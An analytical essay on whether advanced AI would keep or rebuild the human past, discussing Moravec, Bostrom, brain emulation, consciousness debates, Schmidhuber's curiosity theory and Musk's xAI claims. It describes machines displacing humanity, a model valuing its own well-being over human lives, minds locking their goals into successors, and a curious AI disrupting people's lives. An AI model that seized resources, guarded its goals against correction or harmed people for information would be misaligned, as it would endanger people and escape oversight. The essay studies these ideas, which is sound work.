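# Would advanced AI preserve or reconstruct past human civilisation, and why?

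## What it would mean for machines to keep or rebuild a civilisation

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machine minds of the far future would become so powerful that they would replay all of human history many times over, even if they gave it only a tiny part of their attention. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview by Charles Platt, he added that the machines would be interested in us as their ancestors, and that preserving us would require "very little" of them.

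The minds in this prediction are superintelligences: minds that far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. What they would actually do is less clear. Within a few sentences of the interview Moravec goes from preserving us, to re-creating a model of our civilisation, to the thought that we are probably living inside such a model already. A model of a town can be empty of people, though, and a town that somebody lives in cannot. At least four outcomes go under the name of preserving humanity:

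- The machines leave living humans to carry on.
- They keep records, meaning stored information about the past that nobody is running as a mind.
- They build a reconstruction, a model of past people and events inferred from whatever traces remain.
- They run an ancestor simulation, a computer simulation of a civilisation's own past, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious.

### One village, four outcomes

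In 1700 Richard Gough, a farmer and land steward, set out to write a history of Myddle, a parish in Shropshire, an English county on the Welsh border. After describing the parish, the church and the castle, he drew a plan of the church and told the story of the family that sat in each pew. Few villages of the time have a comparable record.

If the machines leave living humans alone, Myddle will still have a church, farms and residents, some of whom may descend from Gough's neighbours. This outcome protects whoever is alive when the machines arrive but does nothing for the dead, including everyone who lived there in 1700. Moravec instead predicted that the machines would remember humanity after it was gone. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt.

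If the machines keep records, they have Gough's book, the registers of baptisms, marriages and burials from 1541 onwards, and the surviving poor relief papers from the parish chest. Morgan-Cutright (2018), in *The Margins of Myddle*, used these papers to study the parish's poor. One of these people, Humphrey Beddow, shows how much even a good archive can miss. Gough's book describes him as a lazy, drunken cobbler. Morgan-Cutright does not claim that he was anything else, but argues that Gough's own position in the parish affected how he portrayed the poor, whom he often treated as a drain on its money. So a machine that kept the book perfectly would be keeping a neighbour's low opinion of Beddow. Copying can also introduce errors. The Bodleian Libraries' *Antiquities and memoirs of the Parish of Myddle*, a 360-page transcript from about 1833, comes from an inaccurate copy of the original.

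A reconstruction would go further than the documents. The machines might combine Gough with the registers, the soil, the old field boundaries and everything they knew about cobblers in other parishes to build a model that could answer questions beyond the written record, such as what Beddow earned in a bad winter or who drank with him. Some answers would be right and others would be educated guesses. The result would resemble a historian's picture of Myddle in far greater detail, and like that picture, it would not contain any actual people.

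In an ancestor simulation, somebody wakes up in Beddow's bed and feels the pain of a headache. Moravec wrote that a person recalled in enough detail "would be as alive there as anywhere". Whether that person would be Beddow or a newcomer with Beddow's name is a separate question. The simulation also need not be faithful to history. Moravec allowed for recall that was "artistically enhanced". The philosophical paper *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) made ancestor simulations famous by arguing that we may well be in one, and it included variations on history as well as history itself.

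The line between a reconstruction and an ancestor simulation is less clear than the definitions suggest. Bostrom considered simulations in which only a few people are conscious and the rest are "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the conscious ones notice nothing odd. Gough might be conscious while everyone in the pews around him was a shadow-person. But Bostrom doubted that shadow-people would take much less computing power to simulate, and thought it was not obvious that something could behave exactly like a human being without having any experience. If that is impossible, machines that refined their model of Beddow until it behaved exactly as he did would create a conscious Beddow, even if they did not intend to.

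### Bits, operations and emulated brains

A bit is the smallest unit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. An operation is one basic step of computation, such as adding two numbers. Keeping something takes bits, and running it also takes operations for as long as it runs.

The 360-page Myddle transcript would take up about seven million bits, assuming eight bits a character and a guessed 2,500 characters a page. Moravec estimated that a human brain would fit in fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and a person with a body and immediate surroundings in about 10<sup>18</sup>. One villager's brain could therefore take up as much storage as a hundred million copies of the transcript. Unlike a stored transcript, a simulated villager would also need continuous computing. The estimates that Bostrom cites for a single brain run from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.

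Numbers of this kind presuppose brain emulation: a program that reproduces a particular brain's working closely enough to behave, and perhaps feel, as that brain did. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, separate this sharply from simulation. In their usage a simulation only has to match what a system does, by whatever means, while an emulation has to do it through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may catch the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to pin down the brain that wrote it. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. (The phrase "ancestor simulation" is older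 than this distinction and ignores it. The brains inside one would have to be emulations, or something close.)

Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, by late 2025, complete wiring diagrams at the level of individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, existed only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in that detail measured about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

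Such mapping also starts from a physical brain, which technicians preserve, slice and photograph. A stored scan would be a record until somebody ran it. There are no brains to scan for Myddle, so the machines would have to work out a brain for Beddow that fitted what they knew of him. A faithful simulation of the long dead therefore has to begin with a reconstruction.

### Substrate independence

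An ancestor simulation also depends on substrate independence, the thesis in the philosophy of mind that a mind can run on any material that carries out the right processes. If the thesis is false, the people in even a perfect digital Myddle may have no inner life. Records do not depend on it, since a parish register is as useful on a chip as on parchment, and neither does a reconstruction without conscious inhabitants.

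Bostrom needed only a modest version of the thesis. He assumed that copying the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse, would in fact produce experience. He did not assume that the thesis is a necessary truth, or that a machine which acts human must be conscious. He called the modest version widely accepted and took it as given.

In the best-known argument that a computer could be conscious, surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts. Each part gives the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaces, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness has gone by the time no living cell is left, then either it vanished with one particular cell or it faded away while the person went on talking as though nothing had happened. Both seem strange, and the easiest way to avoid them is to accept that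 the silicon brain is conscious. Platt reports that Moravec was already using a version of this argument on a schoolmate in high school. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of expert forecasts published in 2025, lists gradual replacement among the considerations in favour of conscious computers, along with the complaint that it would be parochial to suppose that only non-digital materials can support consciousness.

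The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites the philosopher Ned Block's reply that the argument assumes its conclusion: if consciousness depends on the material, then experience would change as the surgery went on, and the patient might not notice. Other critics deny that the first replacement could succeed. Some nerve cells fire partly to protect themselves from damaging by-products of their own metabolism. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. If the parts cannot match the cells, the patient's behaviour will gradually change, and it would not be puzzling if consciousness changed too.

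Seth's own position is biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious. It goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), thought consciousness was a feature of the brain as digestion is a feature of the stomach. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and argues that a simulated brain, however detailed, will be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation. Integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion without relying on biology. It ties consciousness to a particular physical pattern of cause and effect, which, according to *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), ordinary computers lack.

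None of this refutes substrate independence. Seth concedes that biological naturalism is a minority view and that nobody has a conclusive argument for it. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the view. In the first, living tissue matters even if a chip could process information in exactly the same way. A patient with a chip in place of a crucial part of the brain would then give the same reports in every experiment, so no evidence could show that anything was missing. In the second, tissue matters because it can process information in ways that chips cannot. Scientists can test this version, but it is compatible with consciousness being a matter of computation.

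The testable version would also leave superintelligent machines some options, because Seth does not rule out conscious artefacts made with brain-like hardware or synthetic biology. The machines might have to grow a conscious Beddow, or do something close to that, and Bostrom's count of digital operations would then be a poor guide to the resources needed.

### The links in the prediction

Predicting what a mind will do also requires a view of what it wants. A terminal motive is wanting a thing for its own sake, while an instrumental motive is wanting it as a means to some other purpose, and tends to last only as long as that purpose does. Myddle's archive probably owes something to both. Gough, who apparently never intended to publish, seems to have wanted the history for its own sake. The parish officers had a practical reason to keep papers on settlement, the legal status of belonging to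 a parish. Morgan-Cutright explains that settlement gave a person the right to seek relief at the parish's expense.

The prediction that machines will reconstruct the human past then has five links.

1. The machines can compute it: they have the hardware and the methods to infer the past from its traces and, for a simulation, to run the result.
2. The information survives, in the sense that enough traces remain to tell what happened from what merely might have happened.
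3. The cost is small. This means opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same matter, energy or computing time.
4. Some mind wants it, from a terminal or an instrumental motive.
5. Nothing stops that mind, whether a law, a rival or a shared moral prohibition that somebody enforces.

All five links have to hold. Someone who thinks each link is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole at 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. A mind that wants the past badly enough will devote more resources to it, so a stronger motive can offset higher resource requirements. The link about wanting may also be easier to satisfy than it looks, because it requires only one interested mind, not general enthusiasm. Bostrom similarly argues that ancestor simulations would be vanishingly rare only if virtually every advanced civilisation either contained nobody with both the wish and the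 means to run them, or reliably enforced a ban.

The four outcomes lean on these links differently.

| Outcome | Can compute it | Information survives | Cost is small | Some mind wants it | Nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living humans carry on | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed if the machines are indifferent | Needed from every powerful mind |
| Records | Storage only | Needed, but nothing lost has to be inferred | Needed | Needed in the long run | Needed |
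| Reconstruction | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Ancestor simulation | Needed, with substrate independence | Needed only for the real past | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Living humans need no archive or computer, and they might survive even if no one cared about them. But a single powerful mind that wanted their land for something else could wipe them out, while a reconstruction might need only one mind willing to make it. Records can survive neglect for a while, as papers in a parish chest do, but over long periods somebody has to want them enough to copy them. An ancestor simulation can do without surviving information if the simulators do not mind which past they get. A mind content with any English village of about 1700 can invent the people in the pews without consulting Gough or the registers.

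## Moravec's argument from ancestry and cheap memory

Moravec expected the machines to replay both the real past and invented ones. He developed the idea over about a decade, and parts of his argument are scattered across the books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), *Pigs in Cyberspace* and the interview with Platt. He argued that competition will turn matter into computers and that humans in their present form will not survive this. The machines that replace them would descend from human programs, keep some human priorities and be curious about where they came from. He also held that remembering a person in enough detail brings that person back to life, and that minds of such a size could remember everyone with almost no effort.

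### From cleaning robots to a universe of computers

Moravec based his forecast that machines would overtake people on an estimate of the brain's computing power. *The Senses Have no Future* (Moravec, 1997) starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers knew roughly what it computes. About a million fibres leave it, and each signals edges and movement in one patch of the image some ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 operations to produce one such signal, so matching the retina would take about a billion operations per second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, a tenth of the lowest figure Bostrom cites. He expected personal computers to reach that speed by 2030. In *Peek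 at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, an online preview of *Robot*, he acknowledged that his time scale was probably too bold in the short run and too cautious in the long run.

In the future that Moravec described to Platt, robots gain their place by being useful. They start by cleaning houses, then become able to learn and later to plan, and by about 2040 they do every job better than people. Humans live on a tax on fully automated companies and never need to work. Some of these companies move factories and research to the asteroids, where robots need no air and nobody regulates pollution. If a parent company then fails, its research division carries on with no one in charge, as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

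In Moravec's scenario, machines in space compete for matter and sunlight. Once its neighbours have claimed everything nearby, a machine can grow only by making better use of what it has, so it turns its limbs and sense organs into computing elements, then shrinks those to fit in more. Moravec thought open war would be rare, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can take what is left of the combatants. Eventually all the matter in the region is used to compute or store information. Moravec called such a region a cyberspace, and expected it to expand at close to the speed of light and absorb the Earth.

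People could try to join in by transferring their minds to computers. Moravec thought they would do badly, and in *Pigs in Cyberspace* he compared them to someone in a diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. A human mind needs a simulated body to stay sane, and it has to picture data as books or treasure chests. This takes computing time that its competitors spend on work. The obvious way to save time is to drop the body, then the senses, and then to replace the mind's inner thought processes with programs bought from the machines. The resulting mind may think very clearly, but Moravec did not consider it human.

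### What the machines keep, and why

In the 1997 paper, the expanding cyberspace also records what it takes over, including whole biospheres, whose inhabitants may carry on inside it without noticing the change. Anyone alive at that moment would be preserved by something more like a brain scan than a reconstruction from remains.

Reconstructing the dead is harder, and a blog post from The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, quotes the passage of *Mind Children* on how machines might do it. If a complete recording of someone's mind exists, the machines run it. If parts are missing, they fill the gaps from the person's genetic code, film, handwriting, medical records and the memories of associates. If there is no recording at all, they do what archaeologists do with pottery shards and mummies, but with instruments that might measure deeply buried objects atom by atom. Moravec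 thought this could recover long-dead people "in near-perfect detail at any stage of their life". In the interview with Platt, the machines also trace atomic events backward in time. The blog post replies that the result would be more of a caricature, because records mostly capture the outside of a life; an email, for instance, shows what its writer wanted somebody else to read.

None of this explains why the machines would bother. Moravec told Platt that they will be interested in us because "we are their past", just as we are interested in the origins of life on Earth. Platt gives a second reason in his own words, presenting it as the logic behind Moravec's conviction: machine minds will develop from our initial programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA, so they should retain many of our priorities and values.

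*Pigs in Cyberspace* compares the gap between superminds' affairs and human concerns to the gap between our affairs and those of bacteria. People occasionally think about bacteria, even about one particular bacterium under a microscope, so a supermind might once in a long while think about some human event. This version of the argument requires only a passing thought, not affection or shared values.

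### Remembering as re-creation

Moravec thinks remembering a dead grandmother fails to bring her back only because the memory lacks detail. His *Existence as Ascription* describes the basic case of a mind experiencing its own existence inside a computer that, seen from outside, is a simple device stepping through its states. Anyone who rejects substrate independence will reject this step of the argument.

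Moravec (1998) took the idea much further in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, which covers much the same ground as the last chapter of *Robot*. He argued that a simulation can run quickly or slowly, on chips or on tape, in binary or in Roman numerals, and the person inside will notice no difference. Only outsiders need a translation to see what is happening inside. Moravec could find no point at which a translation becomes too far-fetched to count. He concluded that anything can be a simulation of any world, given a large enough table pairing each of the thing's states with a scene, and that even the jostling atoms of a rock can be a mind. On this view, all possible worlds are equally real to whoever lives in them, and a computer simulation only lets outsiders see one.

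This creates a problem for the idea of preservation that the essay does not address. Moravec accepts that simulating a person in pain adds no suffering to the world, because the suffering already exists in its own possible world and the simulation's author only observes it. By the same reasoning, simulating Humphrey Beddow, the Myddle cobbler, gives him no additional life. He would be just as real if the machines never thought about him, so although they might still replay history, doing so would save nobody. Anyone who wants to argue that the machines' interest matters to the dead has to rely on the more modest claim that a detailed simulation is conscious while it runs.

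The last step is to calculate the number of replays. If the machines can perform *C* operations in all, spend a fraction *f* of them on the human past, and need *c* operations for each replay of history, they can run *fC*/*c* replays. When *C* is astronomically large, this number can be large even if *f* is tiny, which is why Moravec needed only "rare infinitesimal flickers of interest". However, the number grows only if interest shrinks more slowly than capacity increases. If minds a million times more powerful give the human past a millionth of the previous share, they replay history exactly as often as before. Their interest might shrink that much if they have found many new things to think about.

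### "I don't consider it a demise"

Platt said that the machines would bring about our demise. Moravec answered that they would be a continuation of us, and would not mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

*Mind Children* gives the reasoning behind this. Moravec holds that people have two inheritances, their genes and their culture, which includes everything we store in nervous systems, libraries and computers. A person's genes usually survive in offspring and relatives, but much of what the person learned is lost. Once machines can maintain and improve themselves, culture no longer needs human bodies and passes directly from one generation of machines to the next. For someone who thinks culture is the important part, losing DNA matters little. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, adds that knowledge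 might be safer in data banks spread through the universe, because on Earth genes and ideas often vanish along with the conditions that produced them. Moravec also told Platt that sooner or later there would be a catastrophe that humans in their present form could not deal with.

People still discuss the idea. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner party at which the host congratulated the guests, who all worked in AI, on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically. According to one guest's paraphrase, he said people could now upload their minds instead.

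The comparison with children is incomplete, because children do not convert their living parents into computing elements, and a parent who dies stays dead however well the children do. Moravec replies that robots are much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are. His claim that this would not be our demise therefore depends on his prediction that the machines will reconstruct us. If they never do, our culture will have outlived everyone who made it.

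Platt's article records many hostile reactions to Moravec's ideas. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose wrote a long essay that twice used the word "horrific" to describe Moravec's ideas. Other critics found the vision inhuman and lacking in art and culture, or pointed to the mass unemployment that would come first. Moravec conceded the unemployment and saw no way to prevent it. He said that people who did not want this future would get used to it.

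These are mainly objections to welcoming the outcome, and someone could share Weizenbaum's horror and still think the forecast correct. Platt's doubts bear more directly on the forecast. He noticed that Moravec spoke of the machines' interest in us almost as an article of faith, and he wondered whether the wish to become more than human had come before the proof that it was a good idea. Moravec rated his projection as at least 50% probable. But he wrote pages about the hardware and only a sentence or two about why the machines would care, so the motive needs a closer look.

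### Whose past would interest the machines?

People who study the origin of life want to know how chemistry turned into biology. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact on the early Earth system*, compared the genes of living microbes to work out what the most recent ancestor of all known life was like. They estimated that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago and had a genome of at least 2.5 million letters, enough for some 2,600 proteins. They reconstructed a type of cell. No biologist is trying to find out what an individual cell did on a given day, and it is hard to see how anyone would use the answer.

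Machines that were interested in us for the same reason would want to know how a species of ape came to build computers. Isaac Newton and the inventors of the computer would matter for that. Myddle might matter as a sample of English farming parishes, and Beddow would hardly matter at all. The New Atlantis post uses the example of simulating Newton's mother to show that the records would be thin. The example is also a good test of motive, because a machine could be fascinated by Newton without being curious about the details of his mother's life.

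Human curiosity about ancestors is not always so general. Families trace great-grandparents who did nothing remarkable, and Morgan-Cutright went through the papers in Myddle's parish chest to study people whom Gough had dismissed. A historian like that with unlimited time might eventually study everybody, but even social historians tend to stop when they learn nothing new from studying another pauper.

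Moravec's *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* takes up a proposal by the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, in which the universe eventually collapses and a mind fills all of it. By their calculation, this mind could do more computing in each half of the remaining time than in the half before, without end. It could therefore recreate every detail of every moment, whereas a mind with finite resources would have to choose, for example between Newton and his mother. This requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses, but in the same year that Moravec wrote the essay, astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up.

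Moravec's own boredom with human history is a reason to doubt that machines would replay all of it. "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?" he asked Platt in 1995, adding that we have surely played out most of the interesting scenarios already. If a human roboticist felt that way, a mind to which we are like bacteria may not want to watch the replays astronomically many times. He did expect many of them to be variations or outright fictions, which might hold the machines' attention better, but machines that want good stories will still skip most of Beddow's winters. Interest in origins makes it plausible that machines would reconstruct how humanity led to them, perhaps with some lives in great detail, but it gives them little reason to simulate every day of everyone's life.

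### Would our values pass to them?

Machines could be curious about their origins without inheriting our values, just as biologists are curious about the first cells, which had no values to pass on. But such machines might treat us as microbiologists treat microbes, keeping a few cultures in the freezer and sterilising the rest. Inherited values matter to Moravec's case because they could lead machines to care about the people they study, and to think even an obscure person worth preserving for their own sake.

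Moravec pictured the inheritance as programming. He told Platt that robots would learn everything they know from us and that their goals would imitate ours, though he was describing the period when they still worked for us. In the modern form of the premise, the inheritance comes through text. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and AI agents, are first trained to predict vast amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further to act as assistants. That writing includes parish histories, family trees, obituaries and quarrels over museums, and it expresses concern for the past in more forms than any programmer could write down. It also contains plenty of indifference to the past, and a system that can describe a value does not necessarily hold it.

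Researchers have begun to measure which values such models express. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from February 2025. They set aside the purely factual ones and used an AI model to identify the values Claude expressed in the remaining 308,210. They found 3,307 distinct values. Helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common, and Claude particularly emphasised historical accuracy when users asked about controversial past events. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28% of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%.

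These are recognisably human values, but only a selection of them, roughly those expected of a good employee. Human writing also contains plenty of piety and revenge, so the text by itself is unlikely to explain why professionalism ranks so high. The developer's later training and the kind of work users bring probably explain much of it. If so, what the machines inherit depends heavily on what their developers choose to reinforce, and developers have no obvious commercial reason to prioritise devotion to the dead.

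In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and checked whether the answers fitted a single consistent ranking. More capable models gave more consistent answers. Nobody is likely to have taught some of the rankings on purpose. In the ranking from OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and the model's own well-being came above that of a middle-class American. The models had to choose even when they had no real preference, so the exact exchange rate deserves little trust. Still, the finding weakens the comparison with DNA, because it suggests that a system can learn from human writing and end up with priorities that very few human writers hold.

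Neither study tested whether a model would devote any resources to the human past, and newer models have since replaced the ones studied. Moravec's premise also has to hold through a long series of redesigns, which his own scenario makes difficult. When Platt suggested that robot companies would look for loopholes in their programmed laws, Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and that everything would depend on how we created it. In his scenario, once the machines are loose in space, minds that cannot support themselves shrink and disappear. A fondness for human history that earns nothing would drain a mind's resources. It might survive as Moravec expected art to, because a few customers with odd tastes will pay for it.

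The minds in his scenario also edit themselves. In *After Life*, one of the first changes a newly transferred human makes is to slow the onset of boredom, and many others follow. If each generation of machines has a 99% chance of keeping a given value, that value has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 generations.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives a reason to expect better odds. A mind that wants something will usually try to keep wanting it, and to build successors that want it too, because otherwise less of it will happen. Machines that cared about Myddle would therefore try to design descendants that also cared about it. But the same reasoning would protect any other goals the machines had when they began designing their successors, including goals that conflict with preserving Myddle. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on what the last generation that people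 train values, and GPT-4o's exchange rate for human lives is a reason not to rely on ancestry to make those values good.

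## Arguments from curiosity and from the value of information

Inherited affection is a weak basis for Moravec's prediction, and a motive that machines would have regardless of their origins would support it better. Moravec expects machines to take an interest in us because we are their past. Other writers expect advanced machines to be curious about nearly everything, and about us as an unusually rich part of it. Machines might also study us for practical reasons, as an oil company studies rocks without being fascinated by them.

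### Interest as compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, and his theory defines interest precisely enough to calculate it. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a learner that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter encoding possible. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write, and someone who knows it can record thousands of falling apples by noting only where each one departed from the law. This is lossless compression, because the law and the departures together restore every original observation. Lossy compression would save more space by discarding departures that seem unimportant.

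The learner earns a reward whenever it finds a better encoding:

reward = length under the old model − length under the new model

Both lengths are in bits and refer to the same data, so the learner gains nothing by just collecting more. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer at a given time to the extent that the observer can encode them briefly. Interest is the rate at which the encoding gets shorter, so something can be both beautiful and boring, like a proof one has known for years. An agent that sits in the dark soon predicts everything it will see, and an agent watching random static on a screen never predicts any of it, so both find their data boring because neither makes progress.

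Suppose a parish register records, for each of 1,000 sons, whether he took up his father's trade. (The numbers are invented.) A learner with no model needs one bit per son to store these answers, or 1,000 bits. It then notices that 900 of the sons did. A code that gives the common answer a shorter symbol needs, on average, −0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 = 0.469 bits per son. The full record then takes 469 bits, plus perhaps 20 to state the rule.

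Next the learner uses birth order, which it already has from the baptisms. All 500 eldest sons followed their fathers, but only 400 of the 500 younger ones did. Encoding the eldest sons now takes no bits, and each younger son needs 0.722 bits, or 361 bits in total. Stating the fuller rule takes perhaps 40 bits.

| What the learner has noticed | Encoded length (bits) | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|
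| Nothing | 1,000 | none |
| Nine sons in ten follow their fathers | 489 | 511 |
| Eldest sons always do, younger sons four times in five | 401 | 88 |
| No further pattern exists | 401 | 0 |

If the next parish has the same customs, the learner can encode that parish's register efficiently from the start and finds it dull. A parish with a different custom, such as every younger son going to sea, would interest the learner again.

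Nothing guarantees that a superintelligence would have this drive. Schmidhuber expects something like it because short explanations of the past usually help to predict the future, so any system with goals has a use for them. He recommends building the drive in from the start, because a learner that seldom receives other rewards might take a very long time to discover that curiosity is useful. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity could harm the learner.

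### How long would the interest last?

In talks and interviews, Schmidhuber has predicted that superintelligent AIs will be fascinated by life and by their own origins in our civilisation, and will want to protect both, at least until they fully understand them. He has also said that they will be interested mostly in one another, as people are in other people.

The words "at least until" matter because a fixed body of data can yield only a limited total reward. The rewards always add up to the first length minus the last. In the register, 511 + 88 = 1,000 − 401 = 599 bits, and a learner that noticed everything at once would have received the same 599. The total can never exceed the raw length minus the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data. Once machines have collected all the surviving traces of the human past, those traces are also a fixed body of data, so their interest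 is limited and a faster mind exhausts it sooner. Research that would keep human historians busy for ten thousand years would last a mind a million times faster less than four days.

A machine that has already read widely may have very little left to learn from any single document. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries only about one bit per letter, so a good model of the language would shorten the Myddle transcript from seven million bits to roughly a million. But a machine that knew English would have learned the regularities behind that compression elsewhere. It could get reward from Gough's book only by learning things about parishes, families and pews that other books did not show.

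One reply is that a machine could never be certain it had fully compressed human history, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given set of data. History might still contain a regularity that no human has noticed. In Schmidhuber's theory, though, the learner pursues the progress it expects. It gets bored with data that have resisted compression so far, and with data that would take more effort to compress than other data would. A machine might therefore stop studying human history before fully understanding it, because it was finding patterns faster elsewhere, such as in the weather on a distant planet.

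The theory also places little value on individuals. After the learner has found every pattern in the register, the 361 bits that remain record which younger sons left their fathers' trades. Schmidhuber's learner treats those bits as noise, though a family historian would consider them the whole point of the register. Similarly, a good model of seventeenth-century cobblers would cover most of Humphrey Beddow's life, and much of what distinguished him from other drunken cobblers would be detail that no rule could compress.

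Even so, a curious machine has a reason to keep the records. Schmidhuber's first instruction to the learner is to store everything, because data are "the only basis of all that can be known about the world". The learner has to test any better model on the original data, so it should keep even the parts that look random. He thinks this is practical even for a brain. If half of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses store six bits each, they hold 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, enough for about 100,000 bits of experience per second for a long lifetime. However, he means the learner's own experience, and a machine would have to decide whether the records in Myddle's parish chest counted as part of that.

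Reconstructions and ancestor simulations are harder to justify on these grounds. A simulation that runs on the machine's own model of history follows rules the machine already has, and any randomness it adds is noise. But a mind with limited computing power can still be surprised by what its own rules imply, as mathematicians are surprised by theorems that follow from axioms they chose. Schmidhuber's account of the curiosity drive covers pure mathematicians too. A curious machine might therefore rerun history to learn whether England would have industrialised without coal, or what Myddle would have become if the Civil War had gone the other way. To answer such questions, it would need to simulate many plausible variants of history. It would have little reason to replay the actual course of events, because it already knows the outcome, and even less reason to replay it twice.

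Schmidhuber offers a second measure of progress that includes running time, under which halving the time needed to recompute the data counts as one bit. A machine could keep finding faster ways to replay the same history, but a thousandfold speedup would add only about ten bits.

Living people could hold a curious AI's interest for longer than an archive could, because they produce new data. They would have to keep doing new things with patterns it could learn, since a billion more lives of a familiar kind would teach it little. The AI might also interfere with their lives. Schmidhuber's learner chooses actions that produce informative data, and disrupting people's lives can be a quick way to learn how they behave.

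### Elon Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk has based a plan for AI safety on curiosity. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said that a superintelligence trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with humanity is much more interesting than one without it. "Understand the universe" is still xAI's mission, and Musk wants its chatbot, Grok, to adopt it.

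Elon Musk explained the reasoning in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. He argued that an AI has to exist in order to understand anything, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. It will also want to know where humanity is going, which requires humanity to continue. Musk called Mars "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it consists of rocks. In his view, eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all alike, and the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity". He added that these were probabilities and that Grok might not adhere to its mission.

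He repeated the claim in a July interview with *The Economist*, saying that a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity", according to Cockatoo's transcript. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), "Musk's latest interview", is an edited Chinese translation of his October conversation with his biographer, Walter Isaacson. In that version, he says a curious AI would naturally regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution, and would find a human society spread over several planets far more valuable for research than a dead universe. He adds that it would probably keep its distance, much as we set the boundaries of a nature reserve but ignore the daily affairs of the chimpanzees inside.

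The chimpanzee comparison recurred on 1 December, when, as Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created in the Image* (2026) reports, Liel Leibovitz questioned Musk about AI and the value of human consciousness on the podcast *God Coded*. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), another edited translation with the same Chinese title, Musk says a superintelligence would see the alliances and wars of nations as we see the fights and reconciliations of chimpanzee tribes, on which we merely take notes. He hopes for the much warmer future of Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish.

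Curiosity by itself seems more likely to produce the reserve. Primatologists want some wild chimpanzees living roughly as they would have lived anyway, but they do not need many. Chimpanzees are endangered even though many people find them fascinating. Patel pointed out in February that humans who try to understand the universe have not extended the chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but chose to protect them. When Patel asked whether this was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he would tell Grok "that's your daddy" and remind it to expand human consciousness. That plan does not rely on curiosity, since an AI that cared about people because Musk had successfully told it to would not need to find them interesting.

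Musk's argument also concerns humanity's future much more than its past. It gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, because the AI wants to see what they do next, but no reason to rebuild Myddle. If the AI is worried about losing information, records may be enough.

### More interesting than what?

Musk moves between wanting to understand the universe and wanting to see interesting things in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that these are different goals and that neither leads where Musk wants. He argues that an AI that only needs to answer "where will humanity go?" can do so most easily if humanity goes nowhere. Most ways to make the universe more understandable, he writes, are things we would not want.

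Schmidhuber's definitions show which goals this objection applies to. A machine whose goal was to have as few unexplained bits as possible could achieve this by simplifying the world, and would be satisfied in the dark room. A machine whose goal was compression progress would leave the dark room at once, because it has nothing to learn there. The objection therefore defeats Musk's argument if the AI's goal is to have everything explained, but an AI that values the process of explaining would prefer a world with some complexity left in it.

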